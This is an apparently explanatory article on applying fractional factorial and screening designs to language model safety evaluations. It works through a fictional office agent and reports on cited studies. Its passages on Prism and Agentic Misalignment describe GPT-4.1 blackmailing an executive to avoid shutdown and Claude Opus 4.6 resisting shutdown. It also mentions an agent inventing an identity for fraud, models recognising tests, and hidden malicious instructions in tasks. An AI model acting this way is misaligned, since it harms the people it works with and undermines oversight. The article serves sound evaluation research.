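# Fractional factorial and screening designs for language model safety evaluation

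## What a designed experiment adds to a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model does something harmful or unauthorised under stated conditions. For a deployed model, these conditions include the task, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and often tools, retrieved documents, a memory of earlier sessions and a reasoning budget. Changing any of these can change what the model does. Fractional factorial designs and screening designs are statistical plans for choosing which combinations of these settings to test when there are too many to test them all. Researchers in agriculture and industry developed them to find out, from a small number of trials, which of many possible causes affect a result.

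As settings are added, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test in full. Seven settings that are each on or off combine in 2⁷ = 128 ways, and twenty combine in 1,048,576. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of language model agents, and each further component would have doubled that number. The number grows faster when settings have more than two values. In *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of the environments in which they tested 23 models. The values they list for those features give about 7.4 million combinations. They collected 628,653 outcomes, so more than nine in ten of the combinations were never tested.

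Testing one realistic set-up many times gives a good estimate of one rate but little evidence about its cause. Suppose a model resists shutdown in a scenario that researchers built to provoke it. As Järviniemi and colleagues point out, the model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario may be adversarial enough to make a model do almost anything. A single rate is consistent with both explanations. Comparing the rates with and without a threat to the model helps to distinguish them, and a designed experiment is a set of many such comparisons planned together.

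### An invented office agent

A *factor* is a setting that the evaluator varies on purpose, such as whether the model has a shell tool for running commands on a computer. Its *levels* are the values it takes. Most screening designs use two, written − and +. A *configuration* is one combination of levels across all the factors, and it forms one row of the design. Statisticians call this a run, but engineers use that word for a single execution of a program. A *sample* is a single execution of the model in one configuration, with one scored outcome.

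The running example is an office agent with seven factors. Both the agent and its numbers are fictional.

| Factor | Setting when on (+) |
|---|---|
| A | Strongly worded goal in the system prompt |
| B | Shell tool |
| C | Untrusted retrieved text |
| D | Persistent memory |
| E | Long context |
| F | Notice that actions are logged |
| G | High reasoning budget |

The outcome of each sample is whether the agent takes an unauthorised action. The true rate, which an evaluator would not know, is 20% when A and B are both on and 4% otherwise. Factors C to G have no effect.

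### Changing one factor at a time

Testing one factor at a time would miss the interaction between A and B. The evaluator would test a baseline with all seven factors off, then each factor on its own, for eight configurations in total. The baseline fails 4% of the time. Turning on only A or only B leaves the rate at 4% because the increase requires both, and the other five configurations also fail 4% of the time. Even a million samples per configuration would only show more precisely that the eight rates are equal, and the evaluator would approve an agent that fails five times as often once an operator gives it both a strongly worded goal and a shell.

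Starting with every factor on and removing one at a time works better here. The failure rate is 20% with everything on and falls to 4% when either A or B is removed. The evaluator now knows that both factors matter, but can't tell whether either does harm alone, because no tested configuration has both off. This result also depends on the choice of baseline. If the failure had required two factors to be off at once, such as no logging notice and a low reasoning budget, these tests would have missed it too.

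Testing one change at a time can overstate the combined effect of several changes as well as miss it. In *CAFE*, Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026) built software for factorial evaluation of AI pipelines and tried it on a question-answering system, with answers scored from 0 to 2. The system averaged 0.36 with the smallest model and no document retrieval. Adding the best form of retrieval raised that average by 1.23, and switching to the largest model instead raised it by 0.77. Adding both gains to the baseline gives a predicted average of 2.36, which is above the maximum score, while the measured average with both changes was 1.78.

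Choosing a baseline because it failed can also mislead an evaluator. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments, and had to modify the environments to provoke some. If an evaluator tunes a scenario containing a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees the rate of misbehaviour fall, some of that fall would have followed almost any change. A configuration selected for a high rate will tend to show a lower one when measured again. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by judging each modification on randomly drawn configurations instead of on the one they expected to fail.

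### Crossing all the factors

A *full factorial* tests every combination of levels, which for the office agent means all 128 configurations. Thirty-two of them have A and B both on. C to G change nothing, so the true rates reduce to four cells:

| | B off | B on |
|---|---|---|
| A off | 4% | 4% |
| A on | 4% | 20% |

The *main effect* of a factor is the average outcome at its + level minus the average at its − level. The average is (4% + 20%)/2 = 12% with A on and 4% with A off, so the main effect of A is 8 percentage points. The same calculation gives 8 points for B. An *interaction* is the extent to which one factor's effect depends on the level of another. For two factors, it equals the average outcome where their signs agree minus the average where they differ. The signs of A and B agree in the 4% and 20% cells, which average 12%, and differ in the other two cells, which are both at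 4%, so the interaction between A and B is also 8 points.

Adding a strongly worded goal produces a 16-point rise with a shell and no rise without one. The main effect averages these to 8 points, which would mislead on its own because it matches neither condition. The interaction measures how much the effect of the goal depends on the shell.

The factorial also uses its samples efficiently. Ten samples per configuration give almost no information about any one configuration, but they total 1,280, so the comparison for A has 640 on each side, with about 77 unauthorised actions expected on one side and 26 on the other. The same 1,280 samples also provide the comparisons for B, C and every interaction. The one-at-a-time plan would divide them among eight configurations, leaving only 160 on each side of a comparison. If samples are independent, the standard error (the typical size of the chance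 error) is about 1.5 percentage points in the factorial and 2.2 in the one-at-a-time plan, where the true differences are zero anyway.

The full design requires 128 configurations. Evaluators must build and check each one before sampling from it, and ten samples per configuration may be manageable for a chat exchange but not for an agent that works for an hour at a time. The 128 configurations let evaluators estimate 128 numbers: the overall average, 7 main effects, 21 two-factor interactions and 99 interactions among three or more factors. Few evaluators want that last group, and a *fractional factorial* gives up most of it by testing only a structured subset of the configurations, perhaps 16 of the 128. The drawback is aliasing, the inability to tell certain effects apart.

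### Origins and working assumptions

Ronald Fisher (1935) and Frank Yates (1937) wrote the seminal works on factorial experiments. According to Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments*, classical factorial experiments typically had four factors or fewer, few enough to test every combination. Lin and Stufken (2025), in *Orthogonal Arrays*, credit David Finney with introducing fractions, which test only some of the combinations, in 1945. A year later Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published a family of two-level plans that need very few configurations. The best known handles up to 11 factors in 12 configurations. In 1961 George Box and J. Stuart Hunter introduced resolution, a grade for how badly a fraction confuses effects with one another, which statisticians still use to compare fractions.

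Sixteen configurations cannot yield 128 estimates, so every fractional design assumes that most effects are negligible. Statisticians usually divide this into two assumptions. Effect sparsity is the assumption that only a few factors drive the outcome. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) describe it in *TCARD* as a long-standing guide to building and analysing screening designs. Effect hierarchy is the assumption that main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than interactions among three or more factors.

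Neither is certain to carry over to software. Wen and colleagues argue that sparsity is often hard to justify in digital products, where many subtle interactions may matter. Krishnamachari (2026) goes further in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, arguing that the most important effects in computer systems research are usually interactions between the method under study and the conditions it runs in.

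The office agent's effects are sparse, with two active factors out of seven, but they do not follow the hierarchy principle, since the interaction is as large as the main effects. The same is true of any failure that needs several conditions at once. If a failure adds 16 points to the rate only when *k* particular factors are all on, every main effect and every interaction among those factors is 16/2ᵏ⁻¹ points in size. That is 8 points for two factors, 4 for three, and 1 for five. Such failures are plausible in safety work, where an agent may need both a reason to overstep and a tool to do it with. Looking for main effects works fairly well when a failure has two conditions but poorly when it has five.

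### Present practice

Published safety studies mostly cross a few factors in full or vary them one at a time. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) is a typical small crossing. It varies the framing and the structure of the prompt given to the judge, the model that scores outputs as harmful or not. Each of the four combinations had three wordings, which made 12 judge prompts, and the outputs came from six models answering the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) is a larger stress test, though only loosely a safety study, in which models play governments in a dispute over Greenland. It crosses eight models, three languages, four conditions and two role set-ups, with 20 games for each of the 192 combinations. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) varies five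 features of an agent's environment, including how firmly it blocks misaligned tool calls, and uses the middle level of that feature as the baseline. One-at-a-time studies usually start from such a baseline, but a crossed design can contain one too.

Järviniemi and colleagues instead drew the levels of their 12 factors independently at random and fitted a logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes) with a term for each factor and none for interactions. Applied to the office agent, this procedure would flag A and B, a clear improvement over the one-at-a-time plan, but the fitted terms would not show that each is harmless without the other.

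Fractional designs appear in research on what AI systems can do. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) studies an agent that writes input files for a geoscience simulator, with four optional add-ons. It tests eight of the 16 possible configurations rather than one add-on at a time, which would miss add-ons that help only in combination. None of the eight had the semantic search tool as its only add-on, but comparing the four configurations that included it with the four that didn't still gave an estimate of its effect. On the validation tasks, it lowered the quality score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the other three add-ons changed the score by more than 0.011. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) reports training small language models under 16 of the 32 combinations of five training choices, twice each.

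Studies of retrieval and prompting have used less regular subsets of the possible combinations. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used a search algorithm to pick 242 of 30,720 combinations of retrieval settings, and ran 167. Xie and colleagues screened components of prompts for arithmetic problems and needed a special design because every prompt had to contain the same number of components. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) treated writing prompts for a DeepSeek model as a multi-factor experiment and used it to compare experimental designs with the same number of responses. Full crossing remains common here too. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), He, Liu and colleagues crossed six factors in 144 configurations of two coding agents, with one sample per configuration.

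Nine searches of the preprint server arXiv, five of them aimed at safety, turned up no safety evaluation since January 2025 that used a Plackett-Burman design or a regular fraction, the textbook kind whose size is a power of two. The searches did not cover the wider web, where AI companies publish much of their own testing, and a keyword search can miss a study that uses a fraction without calling it one. The results therefore fall well short of showing that no such studies exist.

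Software may account for part of the gap. Lukassen and colleagues compared nine evaluation systems and found that only their own, CAFE, supported designed experiments. Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, was among those that did not. The comparison deserves some caution because they were assessing their product against its rivals. Even CAFE builds only full factorial designs so far, and fractional screening is a planned feature.

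## Choosing the factors, their levels and the outcome

An evaluator planning a screen starts by listing what the people who deploy the model can change. For the office agent, this gave the seven factors A to G. The list should also include changes that may be made after deployment. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts newly linked tools, fine-tuning for a specific domain and longer context windows among the significant ones.

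The settings whose effects the evaluator wants to estimate become factors. Other details that can alter the outcome but are of no interest are called nuisance factors, such as the paraphrase of an instruction, the order in which the prompt lists the tools, or the date the model sees. The evaluator can hold a nuisance factor fixed, in which case the results apply only to that value, or balance it. Balancing paraphrases, for example, means using each one equally often at both levels of every factor. The company that serves the model is another nuisance factor. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

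Scenarios need separate treatment because the tasks in a test set matter only as a sample of the tasks the agent will meet. The evaluator draws them from as wide a pool as possible and gives every configuration the same ones. If some configurations got harder tasks than others, the difference in difficulty could be mistaken for an effect of the shell.

Each factor then needs two levels in exact text or code. The office agent's might be these (a token is a word or part of a word):

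| Factor | − level | + level |
|---|---|---|
| A: Goal | "Help staff with the open tickets." | "Close every open ticket today, whatever it takes." |
| B: Shell | No shell installed and none mentioned | Working shell, listed among the tools |
| C: Retrieved text | Three pages from the company's wiki | Three pages of the same length from outside websites |
| D: Memory | Empty memory store | Notes from 20 earlier sessions |
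| E: Context | 5,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens, padded with ordinary office email |
| F: Logging | Notice about opening hours | Notice of the same length that the company logs all actions |
| G: Reasoning budget | 2,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |

The − levels need as much thought as the + levels. If C− meant no retrieved pages, factor C would compare retrieved text with no retrieved text, and its effect would no longer show whether outside text is more dangerous than the company's own.

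### Factors that bundle several changes

A factor's measured effect includes the effects of everything that differs between its two levels. Giving an agent a shell may also lengthen its tool list, add instructions to its prompt and provide a new way to read files. A scaffold that splits a question between several model calls may also remove the answer options.

In a test of AI agents that nine members of the international network ran together, changing the language also changed other parts of the test. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one strand that gave two agents 156 tasks, involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in each of nine languages. Translating a task also meant translating parts of its tools, and mismatches between the task and the tools sometimes made the tools fail. The Hindi version replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile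 payment service, with Airtel Money. One agent's pass rate was about 25 percentage points lower in Telugu than in English, a gap that reflects the combined effect of language, translation quality and altered tools.

Bundling changes into one factor can be sensible. If operators always install the shell together with its instructions, they need to know the effect of the package, and the evaluator can test the parts separately later if the package matters. But the effects of the parts may cancel out. If a shell raises the failure rate by 8 points and a safety warning bundled with it lowers the rate by 8, the package would look harmless and the evaluator would drop it from further testing.

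Removing a sentence from a prompt also shortens the prompt, so evaluators sometimes add a control with neutral text of the same length. Prism, a tool that Louis Thomson built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, adds this control automatically. It investigates how features of an evaluation change a model's behaviour. A lead agent forms a hypothesis and directs three others. One proposes edits to the evaluation, one runs the variants, and one reads the transcripts without knowing the hypothesis or which condition each transcript came from.

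Thomson tried Prism on Agentic Misalignment, which tests how often a model blackmails an executive after learning from company email that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. When Prism removed two passages from the prompt that encouraged GPT-4.1 to act independently of its user, the test's own blackmail score fell from 77.5% to 52.5%, with 40 samples in each condition. In a repeat, the score was 72.5% with the original prompt, 57.5% with the passages removed and 55% with neutral sentences in their place as a control.

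The two edited prompts scored similarly, which suggests only that length did not cause the shift. Prism's agents had planned to treat a shift under the neutral text as a sign that any edit changes behaviour, but the neutral version also lacks the encouragement, so either its removal or the editing itself could be the cause. Separating the two would take a further control that rewords the passages but keeps their meaning. The drops in the repeat are also uncertain, with a standard error of about 11 points.

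Prism changed features one at a time and in groups, but none of its reported experiments on GPT-4.1 crossed them. Removing the two encouraging passages lowered the blackmail score by 20 points across the two experiments. In another experiment, removing an instruction for the model to consider what the situation meant for its own goals lowered the score by 5 points. Removing all three passages together lowered it by 52 points, from 78% to 26%. This drop is 27 points larger than the sum of the separate drops, which suggests an interaction. However, the 27-point difference has a standard error of about 15 points and combines experiments run at different times. Testing all four combinations of the two removals would have estimated the interaction directly.

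A factor can also fail to change anything. One of Prism's agents pointed out that a search-and-replace with the wrong kind of hyphen leaves the prompt unchanged without raising an error. The two levels are then identical, and the evaluator reports that the sentence meant to be changed has no effect. Checking the assembled prompt of every configuration prevents this.

### Levels too close together or too far apart

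The joint exercise's cybersecurity strand tested two open models on 119 hacking puzzles. Starting from a common baseline, the participants changed one setting at a time: the temperature (how random the model's word choices are), the token limit, the prompt or the tools. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, because both models' success rates had nearly levelled off before 1 million. Since both limits were above that point, the result is of little use for predicting how a change in the limit would affect a deployment that stops its agents at 100,000 tokens.

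Seah and colleagues located the flat part by rescoring finished attempts. At each lower token limit, they counted a success only if the agent had stayed within it. This method helps choose levels without new runs, but it assumes that agents would have worked the same way under a tighter limit.

Their tool factor was weak because the participants removed either the Python tool or the Bash tools (Bash is a command-line shell) from the agent's list but left both programs installed. Agents ran Python from Bash, or Bash commands from inside Python, and the statistical analysis found that the factor had no significant effect on success. Removing the Python tool still multiplied token use on one set of puzzles by 13 for one model and 120 for the other. If the office agent could still use a shell through another tool at the B− level, the screen would estimate only the effect of listing the shell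 as a tool. Seah and colleagues recommend stronger interventions, such as uninstalling Python.

Levels set further apart usually make an effect larger and easier to detect, so evaluators who are screening tend to space them widely. In the cybersecurity strand, one model did about as well as usual up to a temperature of 0.85 and worse above it, so a screen comparing 0.55 with 0.85 would have shown little difference. On one set of puzzles, the model's average score was about 39% lower at 1.15 than at 0.55, but this matters only if somebody deploys the model at 1.15. Two levels also cannot reveal a curve. If failures peak at a moderate setting, a low and a high level may give equal failure rates, and evaluators need a third level in between to detect the peak.

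The same temperature setting can also affect models differently. The less sensitive model had extra limits on its choice of unlikely words, which Seah and colleagues suggest may explain why temperature affected it less. Their analysis identifies model E as the more sensitive one. Their list of key findings and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, swap the two models, but the detailed results support the analysis.

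### Impossible and staged combinations

Some combinations of levels make no sense. Suppose the evaluator adds a factor H, an instruction to consult the memory. If no memory is installed, the instruction refers to nothing, and the agent may fail because it is confused. In the cybersecurity strand, participants deliberately created this kind of contradiction by removing tools that the prompts still named. Agents sometimes tried to call the missing tools.

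Deleting impossible configurations from a design can bias the estimated effect of a factor. Suppose an instruction can only be used when the agent has memory, so the configurations with the instruction but no memory are deleted. Suppose also that the agent fails 4% of the time without memory and 10% with it, and that the instruction has no effect. The remaining configurations with the instruction all have memory, so their average failure rate is 10%. Half of those without the instruction have memory, so their average is 7%. The instruction therefore appears to add 3 percentage points, although the difference is due to memory. A regression with terms for both factors corrects this, with some loss of precision.

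It is often simpler to redefine the levels, for example by using an empty memory store, as in the table above, which the agent can still consult. The evaluator can also merge the two factors into one with three levels: no memory, memory, and memory with the instruction. Some designs are built around such constraints from the start.

Other combinations are possible but look staged. An office might plausibly have an urgent goal, a notice about logging, an exposed password or an email announcing the agent's replacement, but a session with all four looks like a test. In the joint exercise, one agent invented an identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while describing the task as an exercise and urging responsible use of such simulations. Among the English tasks, the annotators noticed at least two cases of one model showing awareness that the task was a simulation, and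 five for the other.

*Best Practice* asks evaluators to report any awareness of testing that a model expresses, and notes that a model may be aware without expressing it. In a factorial design, a model may recognize the test more often in some configurations than in others, and part of a factor's measured effect then comes from how test-like the session looks. Evaluators who record expressed awareness for every sample can compare it between levels. Prism did this when it told GPT-4.1 that others would read its private reasoning, and found that the model did not remark more often on being in a test. Discarding the samples that show awareness would bias the comparison between levels if the factor affects which samples remain.

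### One wording among many

The + level of factor A is a single sentence, but the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about strongly worded goals in general. Suppose different pairs of mild and strong wordings would give main effects averaging 8 points, with a standard deviation of 4. The full factorial's standard error of about 1.5 points applies only to the pair it used. For strong wordings in general, the standard error is √(1.5² + 4²), or about 4.3 points, and more samples of the same pair could not reduce it below 4. Dividing the original 1,280 samples among four pairs would reduce it to √(1.5² + 4²/4) = 2.5 points.

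Using several wordings for each level adds more information than taking extra samples of one wording, as long as each wording appears equally often with each level of the other factors. The wordings should differ as operators' own prompts do, so it is better to have four people each write a sentence than to lightly edit one sentence four times, which produces less variation.

### Pilot runs and published guidance

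Small preliminary runs can expose many of these errors. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends a pilot study, an appropriate baseline, a specific type of analysis and safeguards against data leakage. Evaluators use the protocol to bring out a model's full ability, so they look for settings that raise performance. In a safety screen, they look instead for settings that raise the failure rate in ordinary use.

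The network's guide likewise deals mainly with capability tests, and it excludes agents, propensities (how likely a model is to behave in certain ways) and adversarial testing. Much of its advice still applies. It recommends matching the conditions of real use as far as practical, starting with small runs, and recording each change along with its reason and effect. It also recommends dividing the test items into separate sets, with two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. Similarly, evaluators planning a screen can choose levels on one set of scenarios and run the screen on another. Otherwise they may pick a wording because it happened to cause failures in those particular scenarios.

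The guide describes adjusting prompts and settings over successive runs but gives no advice on varying several together. The cybersecurity strand led to similar advice, to run quick sweeps of the settings on a few representative tasks and then optimise them for each model before the full evaluation. One-at-a-time sweeps are good for finding where a token limit starts to constrain the model, but they do not show how the settings interact. An optimised setting may also be one that no operator uses.

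Pilot runs should also confirm that an agent can complete each scenario. One hacking puzzle directed agents to encrypt.txt when the file was actually named encrypt.py, and Seah and colleagues blame the mistake for four failures in ten attempts. In a safety test, such an error could make an agent look safe by stopping it before it can do harm.

### Choosing the outcome

The most direct outcome is a binary record of whether the agent takes an unauthorised action, but at a failure rate of 4%, 100 samples contain only about four such actions. A warning sign that occurs more often provides more information per sample. Suppose the office agent looks up an administrator's password in 20% of sessions, and some factor doubles both this rate and the rate of unauthorised actions. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes about a seventh as many samples as detecting a rise from 4% to 8%. The warning sign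 is useful only if factors that affect password searches also affect unauthorised actions, which the evaluator has to establish separately.

The warning signs in Thomson's case study differ in how useful they are as outcomes. Claude Opus 4.6 never blackmailed the executive, so no factor could lower its blackmail rate. But it resisted the shutdown in at least three-quarters of samples, which leaves room for a factor to show an effect. However, it resisted by arguing while accepting its managers' authority, and an evaluator may not regard that as a step towards blackmail. GPT-4.1 mentioned the affair as possible leverage in its private reasoning in almost every transcript, even when it didn't use the affair in its emails, so this warning sign was too common to distinguish one configuration from another.

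Grading severity also gets more information from each sample because it separates an agent that starts a harmful task from one that finishes it. The fraud strand of the joint exercise recorded refusal, partial execution and complete execution. One agent partly carried out 36% of the fraud tasks in Telugu, compared with 14% in English. The Canadian institute, which annotated the results, attributed the difference to weaker technical ability in Telugu. Scoring partial execution as half of complete execution would therefore make a less capable agent look safer than a more capable one that refuses equally often.

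A single failure category can also combine opposite behaviors. In the exercise's scenarios with a malicious instruction hidden inside a harmless task, an agent failed if it followed the instruction or if it refused the harmless task, so a factor that makes an agent more cautious could raise its failure rate. Recording harm, refusal and technical failure separately avoids this problem. The French institute found a single pass rate across such different scenarios extremely difficult to interpret.

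How the outcome is defined can determine which factors a screen picks out. Agentic Misalignment's own score counts a response as blackmail only if it includes an email to the executive, contains the word "blackmail" or "leverage", and passes a judge model's check. When Prism removed all three passages from the prompt, this score fell by 52 points, but the share of responses that used the affair as leverage in any way fell only from 96% to 90%. GPT-4.1 had mostly switched from threatening the executive directly to asking sympathetic colleagues to pressure him. Even with no judging errors, an evaluator using the built-in score would rank these passages among the most important factors, while one counting any use of leverage would probably drop them. Scoring the same samples both ways takes little extra work, but the evaluator should decide before the screen which outcome to use for choosing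 the factors to keep.

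## Building a fractional factorial and reading its aliases

The usual way to build a fraction is to cross a few factors in full and set the others by rules. For the office agent's seven factors, the smallest fraction of this kind has eight configurations. These yield eight estimates, just enough for the overall average and the seven main effects.

### Eight configurations for seven factors

The evaluator writes out all eight combinations of A, B and C, then sets the signs of the other four factors by multiplying those columns, with − counting as −1 and + as +1. The multiplication rules, which statisticians call *generators*, are D = AB, E = AC, F = BC and G = ABC. For example, A and B are both − in the first row, so D is +.

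| Configuration | A | B | C | D = AB | E = AC | F = BC | G = ABC | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 4% |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 4% |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 4% |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 20% |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 4% |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 4% |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 4% |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 20% |

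In configuration 1, the agent has a mild goal, no shell access, pages from the company's own wiki and a low reasoning budget, but it also has persistent memory, a long context and the logging notice.

Each column has four plus signs and four minus signs, and any two columns contain each of the four possible sign pairs twice. When the evaluator compares the four configurations that have memory with the four that don't, every other factor is on in two configurations in each group, so its main effect cancels out.

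If the evaluator spreads the earlier budget of 1,280 samples over these eight configurations, each comparison still has half the samples on each side, so it is as precise as in the full factorial. The fraction saves the work of building and checking 120 configurations, but it doesn't reduce the number of samples needed for a given precision.

### Finding the aliases

The AB column is + where the signs of A and B agree and − where they differ, so the evaluator would use it to calculate the interaction between A and B. D has the same column in this design. The main effect of memory and the interaction between goal and shell are therefore completely aliased, because the same subtraction gives both.

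A little algebra gives the other aliases. Any column multiplied by itself is a column of +1s, which statisticians write as I. Multiplying both sides of D = AB by D therefore gives I = ABD, and the other generators give I = ACE, I = BCF and I = ABCG. Products of these *words* also equal I. For example, ABD times ACE is A²BCDE, and the A² drops out to leave BCDE. Multiplying the four words together in every possible way gives 15 words in all, which make up the *defining relation*:

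I = ABD = ACE = AFG = BCF = BEG = CDG = DEF
= ABCG = ABEF = ACDF = ADEG = BCDE = BDFG = CEFG
= ABCDEFG

To find the aliases of an effect, the evaluator multiplies each word by it. Multiplying ABD, ACE and AFG by A leaves BD, CE and FG, so those three interactions share a column with A. Doing this for every factor gives the two-factor aliases of all the main effects:

| Main effect | Two-factor interactions in the same column |
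|---|---|
| A: Goal | BD, CE, FG |
| B: Shell | AD, CF, EG |
| C: Retrieved text | AE, BF, DG |
| D: Memory | AB, CG, EF |
| E: Context | AC, BG, DF |
| F: Logging | AG, BC, DE |
| G: Reasoning budget | AF, BE, CD |

All 21 two-factor interactions appear here, each sharing a column with one main effect. Statistical software can list the aliases. TIBCO's *How to Read the Aliases of Main Effects & Interactions Spreadsheet* uses this design as its example, with numbers in place of letters.

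### A harmless factor that looks harmful

With the true rates in the table, A and B each have an estimated main effect of 8 percentage points, as in the full factorial. The estimate for D is also 8 points, and the other four factors are at zero. Memory does nothing, but it appears as harmful as the goal and the shell because the rule D = AB switches it on in both configurations where those two are on together. An evaluator who therefore removed memory from an agent with a strong goal and a shell would leave its failure rate at 20%.

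More samples would not correct this mistake, because in every row either all three of A, B and D are on or exactly one of them is. The eight rates would be the same whether the failure needed the goal and the shell, the goal and memory, the shell and memory, or all three. Three separate effects of 8 points each would also fit. They imply an impossible failure rate of −4% with all three factors off, but the design never tests that combination, and an evaluator with noisy estimates might not notice the problem.

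The sign chosen for the generator also affects the result. With D = −AB, memory would be on only in runs where A and B differ, and it would appear to lower the failure rate by 8 points. An evaluator might then recommend memory as a safeguard.

Each of the four generators can take either sign, which gives 16 fractions of eight configurations that together cover all 128. The fractions have the same aliases except for their signs, so the evaluator can choose one that contains a configuration of particular interest. The fraction above includes the agent with all seven factors on but not the agent with all seven off. The fraction with D = −AB, E = −AC and F = −BC, and G unchanged, includes the all-off agent instead.

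### Resolution and the 16-configuration design

A fraction's resolution is the length of its shortest word. The eight-configuration design's shortest words have three letters, so it has resolution III. A three-letter word splits into one letter and a pair, which aliases a main effect with a two-factor interaction. At resolution IV, the shortest words split into one letter and three, or into two pairs, so main effects are not aliased with two-factor interactions, but some two-factor interactions are aliased with each other. At resolution V, the shortest words split into one letter and four, or two and three, so no main effect or two-factor interaction is aliased with another main effect or two-factor interaction.

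Doubling the office agent's design to 16 configurations allows resolution IV. The evaluator crosses A, B, C and D in full and sets E = ABC, F = BCD and G = ACD:

| Configuration | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | 4% |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | 4% |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | + | − | 4% |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | − | + | + | 20% |
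| 5 | − | − | + | − | + | + | + | 4% |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | − | + | − | 4% |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | − | + | 4% |
| 8 | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | 20% |
| 9 | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | 4% |
| 10 | + | − | − | + | + | + | − | 4% |
| 11 | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | 4% |
| 12 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 20% |
| 13 | − | − | + | + | + | − | − | 4% |
| 14 | + | − | + | + | − | − | + | 4% |
| 15 | − | + | + | + | − | + | − | 4% |
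| 16 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 20% |

The defining relation is now I = ABCE = ABFG = ACDG = ADEF = BCDF = BDEG = CEFG. Memory is on in two of the four configurations with a 20% failure rate and off in the other two, so its estimated effect is correctly zero. The estimated effects of A and B are still 8 points each.

A further 8 points appear in the column shared by three interactions: goal with shell (AB), retrieved text with context length (CE), and the logging notice with the reasoning budget (FG). The main effects support the first explanation. A failure that needed both C and E would have given each a main effect of 8 points, but their estimates are zero. This is still an inference, because two factors can interact even if neither has a main effect. The evaluator can make the inference safer by assigning letters to factors so that a suspected interaction shares its column with two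 that seem implausible.

Resolution IV does not protect against failures that need three conditions. Suppose the office agent failed 20% of the time only when it also had untrusted text, so that A, B and C all had to be on. Long context, which follows the rule E = ABC, would be on in both configurations with this failure rate and would appear to add 4 points, the same as the real main effects of A, B and C.

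A design's generators matter as well as its size. Lin and Stufken's textbook example also fits seven factors into 16 configurations, but with E = AB, F = BCD and G = AD. The words ABE and ADG make this a resolution III design. With the office agent, the interaction between goal and shell would be counted as an effect of long context.

### Why seven factors need 64 configurations for resolution V

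A regular fraction of seven factors needs 64 configurations to reach resolution V or better, which it does with the single word ABCDEFG. Smaller fractions fall short because each factor appears in at most half of the entries in a defining relation, including I. With 16 configurations, the eight entries are I and seven words, so each factor appears in at most four words. The seven words then have at most 28 letters in total, an average of four, so the shortest has at most four. With 32 configurations, there are three words with at most 14 letters in total, so at least one has four letters or fewer.

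| Configurations | Words | Best resolution | Two-factor interactions with no alias of two factors or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | III | 0 of 21 |
| 16 | 7 | IV | 0 of 21 |
| 32 | 3 | IV | up to 15 of 21 |
| 64 | 1 | VII | 21 of 21 |

With five factors, a resolution V design needs only 16 configurations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* used such a design for its five training choices, selecting the 16 combinations in which the product of all five signs is +. Each main effect is aliased only with a four-factor interaction, and each two-factor interaction only with a three-factor interaction.

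The five factors included an attention gate (an extra component in the model's attention layers) and Muon, a training algorithm. The column for their interaction gave an estimated effect on the model's prediction error of +0.0108 in the first set of training runs and +0.0124 in the second. The close agreement suggests that the effect is real, but it doesn't show whether the effect comes from the gate and Muon together or from the three-way interaction of the other factors, which shares the column.

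The gate also shows why an average effect is not enough to decide whether to keep a component. Added alone to a model with none of the five changes, it lowered the prediction error by 0.019. Across the 16 combinations, its average effect was an increase of 0.0018, too small to distinguish from zero. That average doesn't show that the model with all five changes would do as well without the gate, because that model is in the untested half.

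### Minimum aberration

Designs with the same resolution can differ in how many two-factor interactions they alias with one another. Suppose the evaluator can run 32 configurations of the office agent and crosses A to E in full. Setting F = ABC and G = ABD gives the words ABCF, ABDG and CDFG, which alias 15 of the 21 two-factor interactions with one another. Setting F = ABC and G = ABDE gives ABCF, ABDEG and CDEFG. Both designs have resolution IV, but the second has only one four-letter word and aliases only six of these interactions. No pair that includes D, E or G is aliased with another pair, so the evaluator should assign one of those letters to at least one factor in each suspected interaction.

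The *minimum aberration* criterion formalises this choice by selecting the design with the fewest words of the shortest length, then the fewest of the next length, and so on. Zhou and Gilmour (2025), in *The Generalized Word Count in Two-Level Fractional Factorial Designs*, credit it to Fries and Hunter in 1980.

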